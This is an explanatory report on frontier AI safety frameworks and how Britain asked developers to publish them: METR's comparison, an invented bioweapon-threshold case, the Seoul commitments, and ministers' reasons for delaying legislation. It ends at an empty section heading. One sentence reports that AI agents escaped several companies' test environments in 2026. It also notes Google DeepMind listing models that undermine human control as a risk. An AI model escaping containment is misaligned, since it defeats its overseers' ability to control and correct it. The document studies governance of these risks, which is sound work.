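# Published AI company safety policies as a substitute for, or precursor to, legislation

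## What is a company AI safety policy?

A company AI safety policy is a public document in which an AI developer explains how it manages the risks of its models. Companies began publishing the most detailed kind in 2023, the same year the UK government asked leading developers for their policies. Governments have since had to decide how far to rely on these documents. A law may add little except cost and delay if companies write sound policies and follow them, but if they do not, a government that relies on the policies has let the companies that create a serious public risk decide how to manage it.

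Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 no longer does. A general-purpose model can write, program and answer questions in many fields, whereas a narrow one does a single job, such as reading X-rays. A developer is a company that trains frontier models. A bank that builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model is a customer, not a developer.

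Developers publish several kinds of safety document. A model card, or system card, comes out with a particular model and describes its abilities, the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it added. In a frontier safety framework, the developer names dangerous capabilities in advance and says what it will do if a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the promised safeguards are due. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, describes such thresholds as a proxy for risk. A company cannot directly measure the chance that its model will contribute to a catastrophe, so it tests what the model can do and presumes that beyond a certain level the model is too dangerous without extra protection.

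Companies give these frameworks different titles. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) was the first to be published. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

Most of the commitments in company AI safety policies are voluntary, meaning that companies make them publicly but no law requires or enforces them. A binding requirement is a duty set by law, with a penalty for breach. Amodei (2026) refers to both in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Amodei runs Anthropic, which still calls its own policy voluntary. OpenAI wrote a second document in May 2026 to meet new laws in California and the European Union, and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare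 and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management was still voluntary but that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law.

### The parts of a framework

The fullest comparison of these documents is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. The December 2025 edition lists nine common elements in the policies of twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

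| Element | What the company sets out | Companies, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Security of model weights | Protection against theft of the model itself | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Measures to stop users exploiting dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Conditions for halting release | When it will not deploy a model | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 |
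| Full elicitation | Testing that does not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Who oversees the policy, inside or outside the company | 12 |
| Updates | How it will revise the policy | 12 |

All twelve companies promise some safeguards, some oversight and future revisions. Fewer commit to stopping development or to testing a model at full strength, the promises most likely to interfere with a launch. METR counted whether each element was present but did not grade its strength. Under accountability, for example, Anthropic's promise of a roughly annual outside review of its procedures counts the same as xAI's practice of naming staff who "own" particular risks. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its policy that METR quotes, and in August Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules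 after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework too.

A developer applies these elements in sequence, starting by naming a harm and working out how a model could contribute to it, which specialists call threat modelling. The risks that METR found most often are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and automated AI research, which could produce new dangerous abilities faster than people can build protections. Google DeepMind also lists large-scale manipulation and models that undermine human control, while Cohere, which sells to businesses, concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. A company's policy requires no action on a risk it doesn't list, however capable the model.

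Next, the policy sets a threshold, which most companies describe in words. OpenAI reserves its highest cybersecurity level, "Critical", for a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that the company's Astra model was the first to reach that level and therefore needed stronger safeguards. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, uses numbers instead. It accepts a model for release if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. Outsiders can check a number more easily than a phrase, but xAI's number measures how often the model answers, not what it knows, so it gives little assurance of safety if a user finds a way round the refusals.

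Companies differ on when to test their models. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to test every quarter, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold, while Microsoft tests at least every six months. How thoroughly they test matters more. Elicitation means drawing out everything a model can do. Testers remove the training that makes the model refuse, connect it to software tools and write expert prompts, because a capable attacker would do the same. Without these steps, testers can mistake a refusal for an inability to help.

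If a model crosses a threshold, the developer adds two kinds of safeguards. Some limit how the model can be used, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, running classifiers (smaller programs that screen questions and answers) and restricting sensitive functions to vetted customers. Others protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can remove the refusals. Google DeepMind recommends a fairly modest level of security for models that could help with biological or cyber attacks and a much higher level for models that could fully automate its own AI research, but adds that the whole field would have to adopt the higher level.

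The company itself then decides whether to release the model. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. At Cohere the chief scientist has the final say, and at Naver the board does. Such decisions also arise at stages other than public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of November 2026, describes separate controls for research, for use by the company's own staff and for release to the public.

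Last, the company reports, usually in a model card, though some reports are much longer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues step by step that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, and lists ways the argument could be wrong. This is close to what engineers in aviation and nuclear power call a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company is still working towards safety cases of that rigour.

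### An invented case: the novice and the pathogen

Suppose a developer has trained a new model, plans to release it in six weeks, and wants to know whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The procedure below follows the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document OpenAI wrote for the new laws. The model, tests and results are invented.

A developer makes its first judgement before it tests a model, when it writes the threshold and chooses what to compare the model with. OpenAI's threshold covers a model that gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to people with a basic technical background, enough to let them create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with what those people could do without the model, and OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, as its baseline. Amazon compares its models with other publicly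 available research and tools. Public tools improve every year, so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Amazon's.

Testing begins with automated questions about laboratory problems. The developer decided beforehand that a score below 60% would mean the model had not crossed the threshold. The model scores 74%. That does not prove that it has crossed the threshold, because answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, and OpenAI treats such tests as proxies. But the 60% cutoff was a choice, and if it had been 80%, testing could have ended here and the developer could have released the model with ordinary safeguards.

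The developer now pays for a trial. It recruits sixty volunteers with basic scientific training and gives them a harmless task that demands similar skills. Thirty use a version of the model that does not refuse, and thirty use only 2021 tools. Nine succeed in the first group and five in the second. The gap is 13 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to +34. The result is therefore consistent with the model giving no help or with it enabling a further third of novices to succeed.

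Outside biologists look at the transcripts and disagree, so someone at the company must make what OpenAI calls "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold because it could not rule this out. Several developers did the same in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and released models with extra safeguards. Under the same wording, another company could treat the model as below the threshold because the trial had not proved the danger.

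Our developer takes the cautious course: it adds a classifier, limits detailed virology to vetted researchers and tightens control of the weights. Hired testers spend 300 hours attacking the result and find two ways past the classifier. Engineers close both, but nobody knows how many others remain. The risk left after safeguards is called residual risk, and under OpenAI's rule, the company does not release a model while that risk exceeds "acceptable" levels. OpenAI's account of how it accepts risk gives no figure for the probability it would tolerate, so the people making the decision must judge what is acceptable.

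The advisory group recommends release after two more weeks of testing. A rival is about to launch, and the chief executive may accept or reject the recommendation. If the chief executive accepts, the developer releases the model two weeks late and publishes a model card summarising the tests and explaining that the company treated the model as above the threshold. The developer justifiably leaves out the questions, the transcripts and the two attacks because they would help an attacker, but an outsider would need them to judge whether the decision was right.

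### How publication could change conduct

A developer could follow every step described so far in private, without any law requiring it. The case for publishing depends on several ways a public promise might change what a company does.

Reputation is the most obvious way a published policy can bind a company, because the company can be caught breaking its stated commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" and credits earlier versions with acting as a "forcing function", a deadline that made work happen. Reputational pressure depends on outsiders recognising a breach, and Pistillo notes critics' complaint that loosely defined thresholds invite different interpretations. The pressure is also weak when a company has promised little of substance.

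Employees see far more of what happens inside a company than journalists do. A published policy gives them a written standard to hold managers to, and several companies have set up channels for raising concerns. OpenAI lets any employee raise a possible violation and ask for a summary of test results, and Anthropic's staff can report non-compliance anonymously. People who can train frontier models are scarce, so companies have reason to take their objections seriously. Many also own shares in their employer, which gives them a financial reason not to object.

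Investors and customers could insist on a sound policy before they invest or buy. Cohere says it is accountable to its customers, among others, and helps them run their own tests before launch. Commercial pressure probably works best for failures that harm the buyer, such as leaked data. A company that licenses a model to sort its invoices has much less reason to pay for protection against a pandemic, because most of the victims would be people outside the contract.

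Companies may copy their rivals' safety policies. Anthropic lists setting an example among the ways it hopes to spread good practice, and the number of frameworks grew from one in September 2023 to twelve by December 2025. Imitation does not explain all of this growth, because sixteen companies promised governments in May 2024 that they would publish frameworks under the Seoul commitments, and four more joined later. Competition can also lower standards, since a company that pauses alone may lose ground to one that does not.

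The courts offer a slower route. In a negligence claim, a judge asks whether the defendant met the standard of care, meaning the care that a reasonable person in its position would have taken. If most developers' published policies say that they test for biological risks before release, a claimant can use those policies as evidence of what a reasonable developer does. The claimant can also use a developer's own policy as evidence that it knew of a danger and thought a precaution feasible. Neither kind of evidence settles a case, and a claimant can sue only after someone has suffered harm. The prospect of being sued over a promise also gives a company's lawyers a reason to make it vague.

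### Substitutes, precursors and four tests

If these routes are strong enough, a published policy can substitute for a law by making the law unnecessary. A policy can also be a precursor to a law by showing what the law should require. The two claims call for different evidence. To be a substitute, a policy has to restrain companies even when restraint is expensive. A policy that fails this test can still be a useful precursor, because legislators can borrow a well-designed threshold from a company that ignored it.

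Several tests help to show whether a company's safety policy is working as a substitute for legislation or a precursor to it. The first is whether companies published what they promised, which anyone can check by comparing the documents with the promises. The second is whether the content is sound, which takes expertise and a standard to measure against. The third is whether companies followed their policies. Much of the evidence for this is inside the company, and a vague policy is easy to follow, so compliance means little unless the content is also sound.

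The last and hardest test is whether the policy led companies to act differently than they otherwise would have. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace. The pause shows that a developer will sometimes choose to hold models back, but it does not show why. Anthropic may have been following its written policy, responding to its staff's worries, or taking account of the legislation that Amodei was proposing that same month. Better evidence comes from cases where a company's promise conflicted with its commercial interest, and from comparing companies that made a promise with companies that did not.

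## What has Britain asked AI companies to publish, and what did it get?

Britain has asked AI companies for safety policies twice. In September 2023 it asked leading developers to describe how they managed risk in nine areas, and seven companies answered. In May 2024 Britain and South Korea got sixteen companies to promise to publish frontier safety frameworks with thresholds by a fixed date. Nine had one in place by that date.

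### The request of September 2023

Michelle Donelan, Technology Secretary in Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, first asked AI companies to publish their safety policies ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight governments signed a declaration there on the risks of frontier AI, and the leading companies attended. The British government thought it was too early to write a law. It stated two modest aims for the policies, which were to increase transparency and to let companies pick up good practice from one another.

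The request covered nine areas, which appear in the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023).

| Area | What the company had to describe |
|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | How it manages risk as its models become more capable |
| Model evaluations and red teaming | How it tests models for danger, including by attacking them |
| Model reporting and information sharing | What it tells governments and users about its models |
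| Security controls | How it protects its systems, above all the model weights |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | How outsiders can tell it about flaws they find |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | How people can tell that AI made or altered something |
| Research on risks posed by AI | What it does to find and reduce new dangers |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | How it stops and detects harmful use after release |
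| Data input controls and audits | How it finds and removes training data that could make a model dangerous |

Responsible capability scaling was the most demanding of these. A company would decide in advance which risks to watch for, whom to notify if it found them, and how dangerous a model would have to be before the company slowed or paused its work. A frontier safety framework does nearly the same thing. A company could answer most of the other questions by describing its existing security team or research programme, without promising to limit its work.

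Accounts differ on whether six or seven companies answered, because one was late. The government's 27 October announcement, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, named Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Inflection, a start-up that made a companion chatbot, joined the list afterwards. Donelan's department named all seven when it reported to Parliament on 9 November in *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

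### The companion document

On the same day as the six policies, the government published a paper on what such policies might contain. It listed 42 practices under the nine headings. For example, developers could pay outsiders to try to hack their systems, invite others to inspect their training data, or prepare to withdraw a model quickly if people began to seriously misuse it.

The paper was weak guidance. In the notes to its announcement, the UK Government said the practices "do not represent government policy that must be enacted". They were a reference for companies writing a policy and for members of the public reading one. Companies could apply them however suited their own models. The government also acknowledged that nobody had yet established best practice for frontier AI, and that some of the 42 practices were ideas academics and campaigners were discussing, which no company had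 necessarily tried.

The UK Government says officials wrote the paper with help from research institutes, civil society and the companies. Consulting the companies was sensible because they had most of the practical experience. It also means that the list is partly the industry's view of what it could reasonably do, and that a company might follow all 42 practices and still run a serious risk.

### How the answers scored

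Within days, a group led from the University of Cambridge had scored the companies' answers against the 42 practices in the government's paper. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, describes the method. Fifteen researchers from AI safety, regulation, security and forecasting gave a company 2 points for each practice its policy met, 1 if it might have met it, and 0 if it did not, for a maximum of 84. At least two people scored or checked every item separately. The group left out Inflection.

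| Company | Score | Grade | Strongest on | Lost most points on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Capability scaling | Controls on training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Internal approval for use of data | Capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Security | Capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Safety research | Capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Physical security of data centres | Reporting and information sharing |
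| Meta | 48% | F | Research on risks | Security of weights, and misuse |

The three companies in the middle are nearly tied. Google DeepMind's 75% is 63 points and OpenAI's 74% is about 62, so a single practice rated "maybe" instead of "meets" would explain why OpenAI ranks behind. The gap at the bottom is more meaningful, because a policy so vague that it "might" meet every practice on the list would earn 50%, slightly more than Meta got.

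The question about scaling policies was the only one that bore directly on when a company would stop, and only Anthropic of the six companies had published such a policy. Google DeepMind wrote that it was still preparing its approach. OpenAI had announced a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" but had not finished it, and had not said whether it would include fixed thresholds or preparations for a pause. Microsoft referred readers to OpenAI's unfinished document.

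No company followed the practice of inviting outsiders to assess its training data and sharing the results of its audits. None showed that it was ready for the worst cases of misuse, for instance by being able to roll back a model quickly. All six did poorly on sharing information with governments. But all six followed the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues took as a hint that the government had worded that practice too loosely.

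Meta scored low largely because it had chosen, as a business decision, to let anyone download the weights of its main models at the time. A company that does this cannot keep the weights secure, monitor how people use them, or take them back. The government's paper said that openly releasing low-risk models could help outsiders find flaws, but that it also removes many of the usual defences against misuse. To score much higher, Meta would have had to change how it released its models.

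These scores measure what companies wrote about their practices, so a company would get 0 for a good practice it forgot to mention and 2 for describing one it had never carried out. Anthropic lost marks on data because the reviewers thought it had read the question as being about users' data, not training data in general, so its score is weak evidence of how carefully it chose its training data. Amazon's answer was short, and the reviewers could not give credit for what it left out. The scoring also gave every practice equal weight, so labelling AI-generated pictures counted as much as deciding when to stop building a model.

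The companies published their policies on the same day that the list of 42 practices came out. They had answered nine broad questions, and the reviewers then marked them on the 42 narrower practices. Some companies had probably seen drafts of the paper, because they contributed to it. Even so, a missing answer in October 2023 may sometimes mean that nobody had asked the question in that form. The reviewers called their work rapid, invited criticism, and published the spreadsheet so that readers could change the marks. They also concluded that regulation was needed to make companies follow good practice, a conclusion the government had not drawn.

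Two other readers reviewed the same six policies that week and agreed with the Cambridge group about the top and bottom of the table, though not the middle. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind well behind. Matthew Gray, who read the documents more closely, thought Anthropic and OpenAI were about equal. Both placed Meta last. Gray also doubted how much anyone could learn from comparing the policies. For example, one company offered up to $15,000 to people who reported flaws and another up to $20,000, and he found it hard to see what followed from the difference. He thought judging the companies properly would require looking at their track records.

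### What the request left out

Soares believes that smarter-than-human AI built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction, but he thought most of the nine questions were reasonable. He criticized the government for what it had not asked for, beginning with an independent assessment of risk. He proposed that a panel of actuaries, the people who price risk for insurers, estimate how much danger each company's work imposed on everyone else. The panel would assess that danger separately from any benefits, and governments could use the estimate to decide whether a company could continue.

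Soares also pointed out that the government had asked companies when they would pause but had not worked out what it would do after they paused. If a developer stopped because tests showed that its next model would be too dangerous, smaller groups using cheaper chips and published methods might be only a year or two behind. He wanted governments to prepare for that situation, limit the computing power available to developers, keep track of advanced chips and halt further improvements to them. He thought asking companies to write down their policies was useful but much less important.

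How much of this to accept depends largely on how dangerous one thinks the technology is. Few people who regard the risk as moderate would want to halt progress in chips, but the case for independent assessment holds at almost any level of risk. Someone who read all seven policies in 2023 could learn that a company tested whether its models could help with biological weapons, but not whether the company or anyone else thought the remaining chance of disaster was one in a hundred or one in a million. At Bletchley the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. This went beyond the written policies, but it covered only the abilities of particular models, and nobody agreed to estimate the overall risk.

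### The Seoul commitments

Britain's second request produced a more exact promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed on 21 May 2024 at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu is Chinese. The American firms Magic and Nvidia and the Chinese firms 01.AI and MiniMax signed later.

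In 2023 companies could describe whatever they were doing, but the Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. In its framework, each company would set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, explain how it had chosen them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could bring the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. In remarks quoted in ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*, Donelan highlighted this last promise and the fact that companies from China and the Emirates had made it.

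The commitments were still voluntary and left companies wide discretion. Each company chose its own thresholds and could withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. On outside scrutiny, the signatories promised only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in assessing risks, so a company could keep that promise by saying that none were.

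Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before they signed, Google DeepMind only days before. Naver followed in June 2024 and Magic in July. Little more appeared until February 2025, when Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon all published within about a week, the last of them as the Paris summit opened. xAI published a draft that applied only to future models. The company promised a final version within three months but took six. Nvidia, which had signed after Seoul, had published a framework by the spring.

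So nine of the original sixteen published on time, one had a draft, and six had nothing that METR counts. Little had changed by December 2025, when eight of the twenty signatories were still missing from METR's list: 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR lists only frontier safety policies, so a signatory that had published a more general statement about AI risk would not appear.

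Inflection's absence matters less than Mistral's or Zhipu's. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff two months before the Seoul summit, and Inflection had largely stopped competing at the frontier by the time it signed, while Mistral and Zhipu went on releasing capable models. All three Chinese signatories are among the missing, which somewhat weakens Donelan's point about how widely the promise reached.

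OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably have published their frameworks without the deadline, since both were already writing one in 2023 and published before they signed. But Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had no scaling policies of their own in October 2023, and all three published one in the last days before the deadline. That timing is hard to explain unless the promise influenced them. Microsoft, which had earlier pointed to OpenAI's unfinished policy, published a framework that graded dangerous abilities from low to critical. Meta, which had come last in the Cambridge table, wrote that it would stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk.

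This is close to the strongest evidence that voluntary commitments lead companies to publish. A specific promise with a date led large companies that cared about their standing with governments to publish documents, but it had little visible effect on several others. The same comparison will be harder to make in future because California has required large developers to publish a framework since January 2026, so a company that publishes one now may be obeying the law rather than keeping its word. Critics have since accused some signatories of failing to follow what they published.

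### Two pledges in late 2026

Governments and others kept asking AI companies for voluntary pledges after AI agents escaped from several companies' test environments in 2026. The newer pledges focus less on publication.

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short agreement at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and treats it as the White House's own plan. The companies agreed to four layers of control: safeguards during training and use, an internal team to check that the safeguards work, an external auditor to check again, and an independent board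 committee to receive the reports.

An outside auditor is more than Britain secured in writing in 2023 or 2024, but the auditor reports to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the auditor's findings. On 3 December the White House and the companies set deadlines. According to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the internal teams and outside evaluators must be in place by 31 December, and the controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse calls these deadlines binding, but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the whole accord as "nonbinding". The disagreement may not matter much, because nobody has said what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

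Trump called the accord "morally binding" and has opposed new safety legislation, but the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, found that passage vague and reported that Amodei, one of the signatories, called the accord only "a start". Amodei thus treated it as a precursor to something stronger, while David Sacks, a sponsor of the accord who advises Trump on AI, treated it as a substitute by presenting it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility.

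The most recent pledge is British but did not come from ministers. In September 2026 King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, his estate in Scotland, to see whether they could agree on a set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs, ran the confidential talks that followed and, according to LaCasse, drafted them. It published the ten principles on 4 December. They include prudence at the frontier, human accountability and a fair sharing of benefits. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) adds that people should remain responsible for the most consequential decisions.

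*Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) presents the principles as values for judging choices and disclaims any wish to prescribe a regulatory system. LaCasse quotes a promise of models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", but the principles have no equivalent of the Seoul deadline or the White House auditor. It is also unclear who has agreed to them. LaCasse, citing the BBC, refers to Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. The foundation names companies whose staff took part, and *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the principles carry no list of signatories. Without one, an outsider who thought a company had broken the principles would first have to establish that the company had accepted them.

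## Why did ministers prefer published policies to a law?

Ministers under three prime ministers gave five main reasons for relying on published policies and other voluntary measures. They said they knew too little to write a good law, that early rules would go out of date and discourage innovation, and that cooperation gave Britain access to new models. They also said that foreign developers might withhold their models if Britain passed a law, and that existing law already constrained them. Some of these are reasons to delay legislation, while others, if sound, would justify Britain never legislating on its own.

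### Too little was understood

Rishi Sunak gave the best-known reason in a speech at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023, the day before six companies published their policies. He said that Britain would not "rush to regulate" and asked how the government could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand" (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*).

Sunak had good reason to wait before legislating. A law has to define whom it covers, what they must do, and how an inspector can check compliance. In 2023 only the companies building frontier models were testing them for safety, and Sunak said that even they did not always understand what their models might become able to do. A law written then could have made companies spend heavily on the wrong tests and given the public false reassurance. Sunak wanted the state to learn first. He had already put £100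 million into a taskforce, and in the speech he announced what became AISI, the government institute that tests models.

In the same speech, Sunak said developers were competing to build the best models fastest, so "we should not rely on them marking their own homework". He added that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. His answer was AISI, not the published policies. But AISI could examine a model only if the company agreed.

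Several academics replied that day in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023). Brent Mittelstadt, who studies the ethics of AI, thought Sunak's view of human ignorance "overly bleak" because much research already existed on how AI works and on its social risks. He pointed to European data protection rules from 1995 and to discrimination law, which set out what society would accept without waiting for each new technology. He argued that if governments waited, companies would decide what was acceptable and governments would have to deal with the consequences. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher, cited *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's book on the American car industry, as evidence that no industry can regulate itself.

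Mittelstadt's examples fit some risks better than others. Refusing someone a loan because of their race is wrong, and a legislator can forbid it whatever software the bank uses. Helping to build a biological weapon is also wrong, but a legislator cannot work out from that how much testing a developer should do before releasing a model.

A government's ignorance about AI is a much stronger argument against some laws than others. A government has to know which safeguards work before it can prescribe them, but it needs to know far less to make developers report what they are training, what their tests found and what went wrong. Those reports would also reduce its ignorance. Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer who doubted the value of speculating about long-term risks, came close to this view. He wanted independent researchers to study the failures of self-driving taxis, and thought regulation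 might be necessary if the companies refused to share their data. The United States was already moving toward required reporting. At the time of the Bletchley summit, President Biden ordered developers of the most advanced new models to report their training runs and safety tests, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025).

### The evidence dilemma

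Sunak's question reflects a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early has little evidence and may choose a useless or harmful rule, but if it waits for better evidence, that evidence may come from a disaster. Waiting is sensible only if the evidence arrives early enough for Parliament to act before the harm occurs.

In November 2023, Donelan, then Technology Secretary, told the Commons that a law would take about a year to pass and that the next set of models would arrive within six months, according to LBC's *Government not rushing into new AI laws, says Science Secretary* (2023). She concluded that it had been right to get companies to agree to testing first, but accepted that "we will have to eventually legislate".

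Her numbers also support starting on a law at once. If new models arrive every six months and a law takes a year, a government that begins drafting when it sees a dangerous model will finish about two generations of models too late. When the government again put off legislation in February 2024, a critic quoted by PoliticsHome argued that ministers should not wait for companies to stop cooperating, or for "a Post Office-style scandal", a reference to the wrongful conviction of hundreds of people who ran post offices on evidence from faulty software. The government could also have accepted the companies' offer in November 2023 and introduced a bill the same month.

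Waiting for evidence can work when harm comes one case at a time. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave an example in February 2026 to *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), an inquiry by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Officials had found that the Online Safety Act might not cover some AI chatbots, and the government asked Parliament for powers to close the gap. Narayan said the government wanted to move fast partly because of testimony from bereaved parents, though their children's experiences had involved the internet generally and not chatbots. Making law in response to harm is grim, but it can prevent the next case. It would be a much worse way to deal with engineered pandemics, because the first one could kill a very large number of people.

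### Early rules might go out of date

The government made its most careful case for waiting in February 2024, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The department warned that binding measures introduced too soon could fail to address the risks, quickly go out of date, or stifle innovation. Ministers had been saying something similar since March 2023, when a white paper setting out the government's plans called specific rules for models like ChatGPT "premature".

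Rules about AI can quickly become outdated. Ritchie and colleagues report that the computing power used to train the most capable models was growing about fourfold a year. If Parliament had set a legal threshold at the level used for the leading models of 2023, then at that rate the leading models of 2026 would be trained with 64 times as much, and the threshold would cover many ordinary, low-risk models built by small companies. A fixed list of tests would cover too little, because new models would develop dangerous abilities that the tests did not check for.

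The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology saw voluntary measures, including these policies, as a precursor to legislation, which it expected every country to need "once understanding of risk has matured". Until then, voluntary measures would let the government "test and learn what works", improve its technical understanding, and build agreement on hard questions such as whether a developer should ever have to pause.

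The department also acknowledged that the approach could fail. Companies were competing intensely to release more capable models, and their commercial incentives might not match the public good. If more companies began building such models, voluntary arrangements would become much harder to manage. The department thought voluntary measures might prove too weak for the risk, in which case countries would want binding ones.

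The department would consider legislation only if several conditions held:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate
- officials had identified measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way
- ministers were not confident that every relevant company would carry out voluntary measures effectively
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks
- a law could reduce the risks significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

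These are reasonable conditions for passing any law. But the department set no date or measurement for them, so a minister reluctant to legislate could always judge that one was unmet. Some were closer to being met than such a judgment would imply. Within a year, several companies had missed the Seoul deadline, which makes it hard to be confident about every relevant company. On existing powers, the department itself wrote that many legal frameworks "may not effectively mitigate" the risks of the most capable models.

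The same document also partly answers the worry that a law would become outdated. It proposed "dynamic thresholds", based on both computing power and tests of dangerous abilities, which officials would adjust as AI advanced. Parliament could write a general duty into law and leave the technical detail to a regulator, and Ritchie and colleagues recommend a flexible regulator of this kind. Parliament would then be handing considerable power to officials, and companies would know less about what they might have to do next year. But delaying a law also harms business. Ritchie and colleagues quote the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which warned in 2024 that innovation could suffer because companies did not know what rules were coming, and that other countries would increasingly set the terms. The risk of obsolescence is therefore a good argument against a detailed statute,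 but a much weaker one against any law.

### Cooperation gave Britain access

In his 2023 speech, Sunak said that AI companies had given Britain "privileged access to their models", which no other country had. Britain got this access sooner than it could have by passing a law.

A serious argument for keeping the arrangement voluntary is that a tester with no power to punish may hear about problems that an inspector would never learn of. A company that shows outsiders an unreleased model exposes its secrets and mistakes. If the testers could fine it or block the release, its lawyers would want to supervise every conversation, and its engineers might hand over only what the law required. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AISI's access to models before release was "unparalleled globally". He had seen no reason to think that changing how the institute was set up would improve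 its access, but he promised to keep the question under review.

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the first Technology Secretary in the Labour government elected that July, said the voluntary agreement on testing was working and called it "a good code", but still planned to make such agreements legally binding, according to Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. A voluntary agreement can work well for years and still fail when a company finds a problem it would rather hide, because the government can't insist on access when it matters most.

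Depending on companies for access can also make a government timid. If ministers believe a new duty would annoy the companies and lead them to withdraw AISI's access, the companies have some influence over policy without having to ask. A law could require a basic set of tests and leave any further cooperation voluntary. Nobody knows how much goodwill AISI would lose under such a law, because it has never had the power to compel anyone.

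### The developers are abroad

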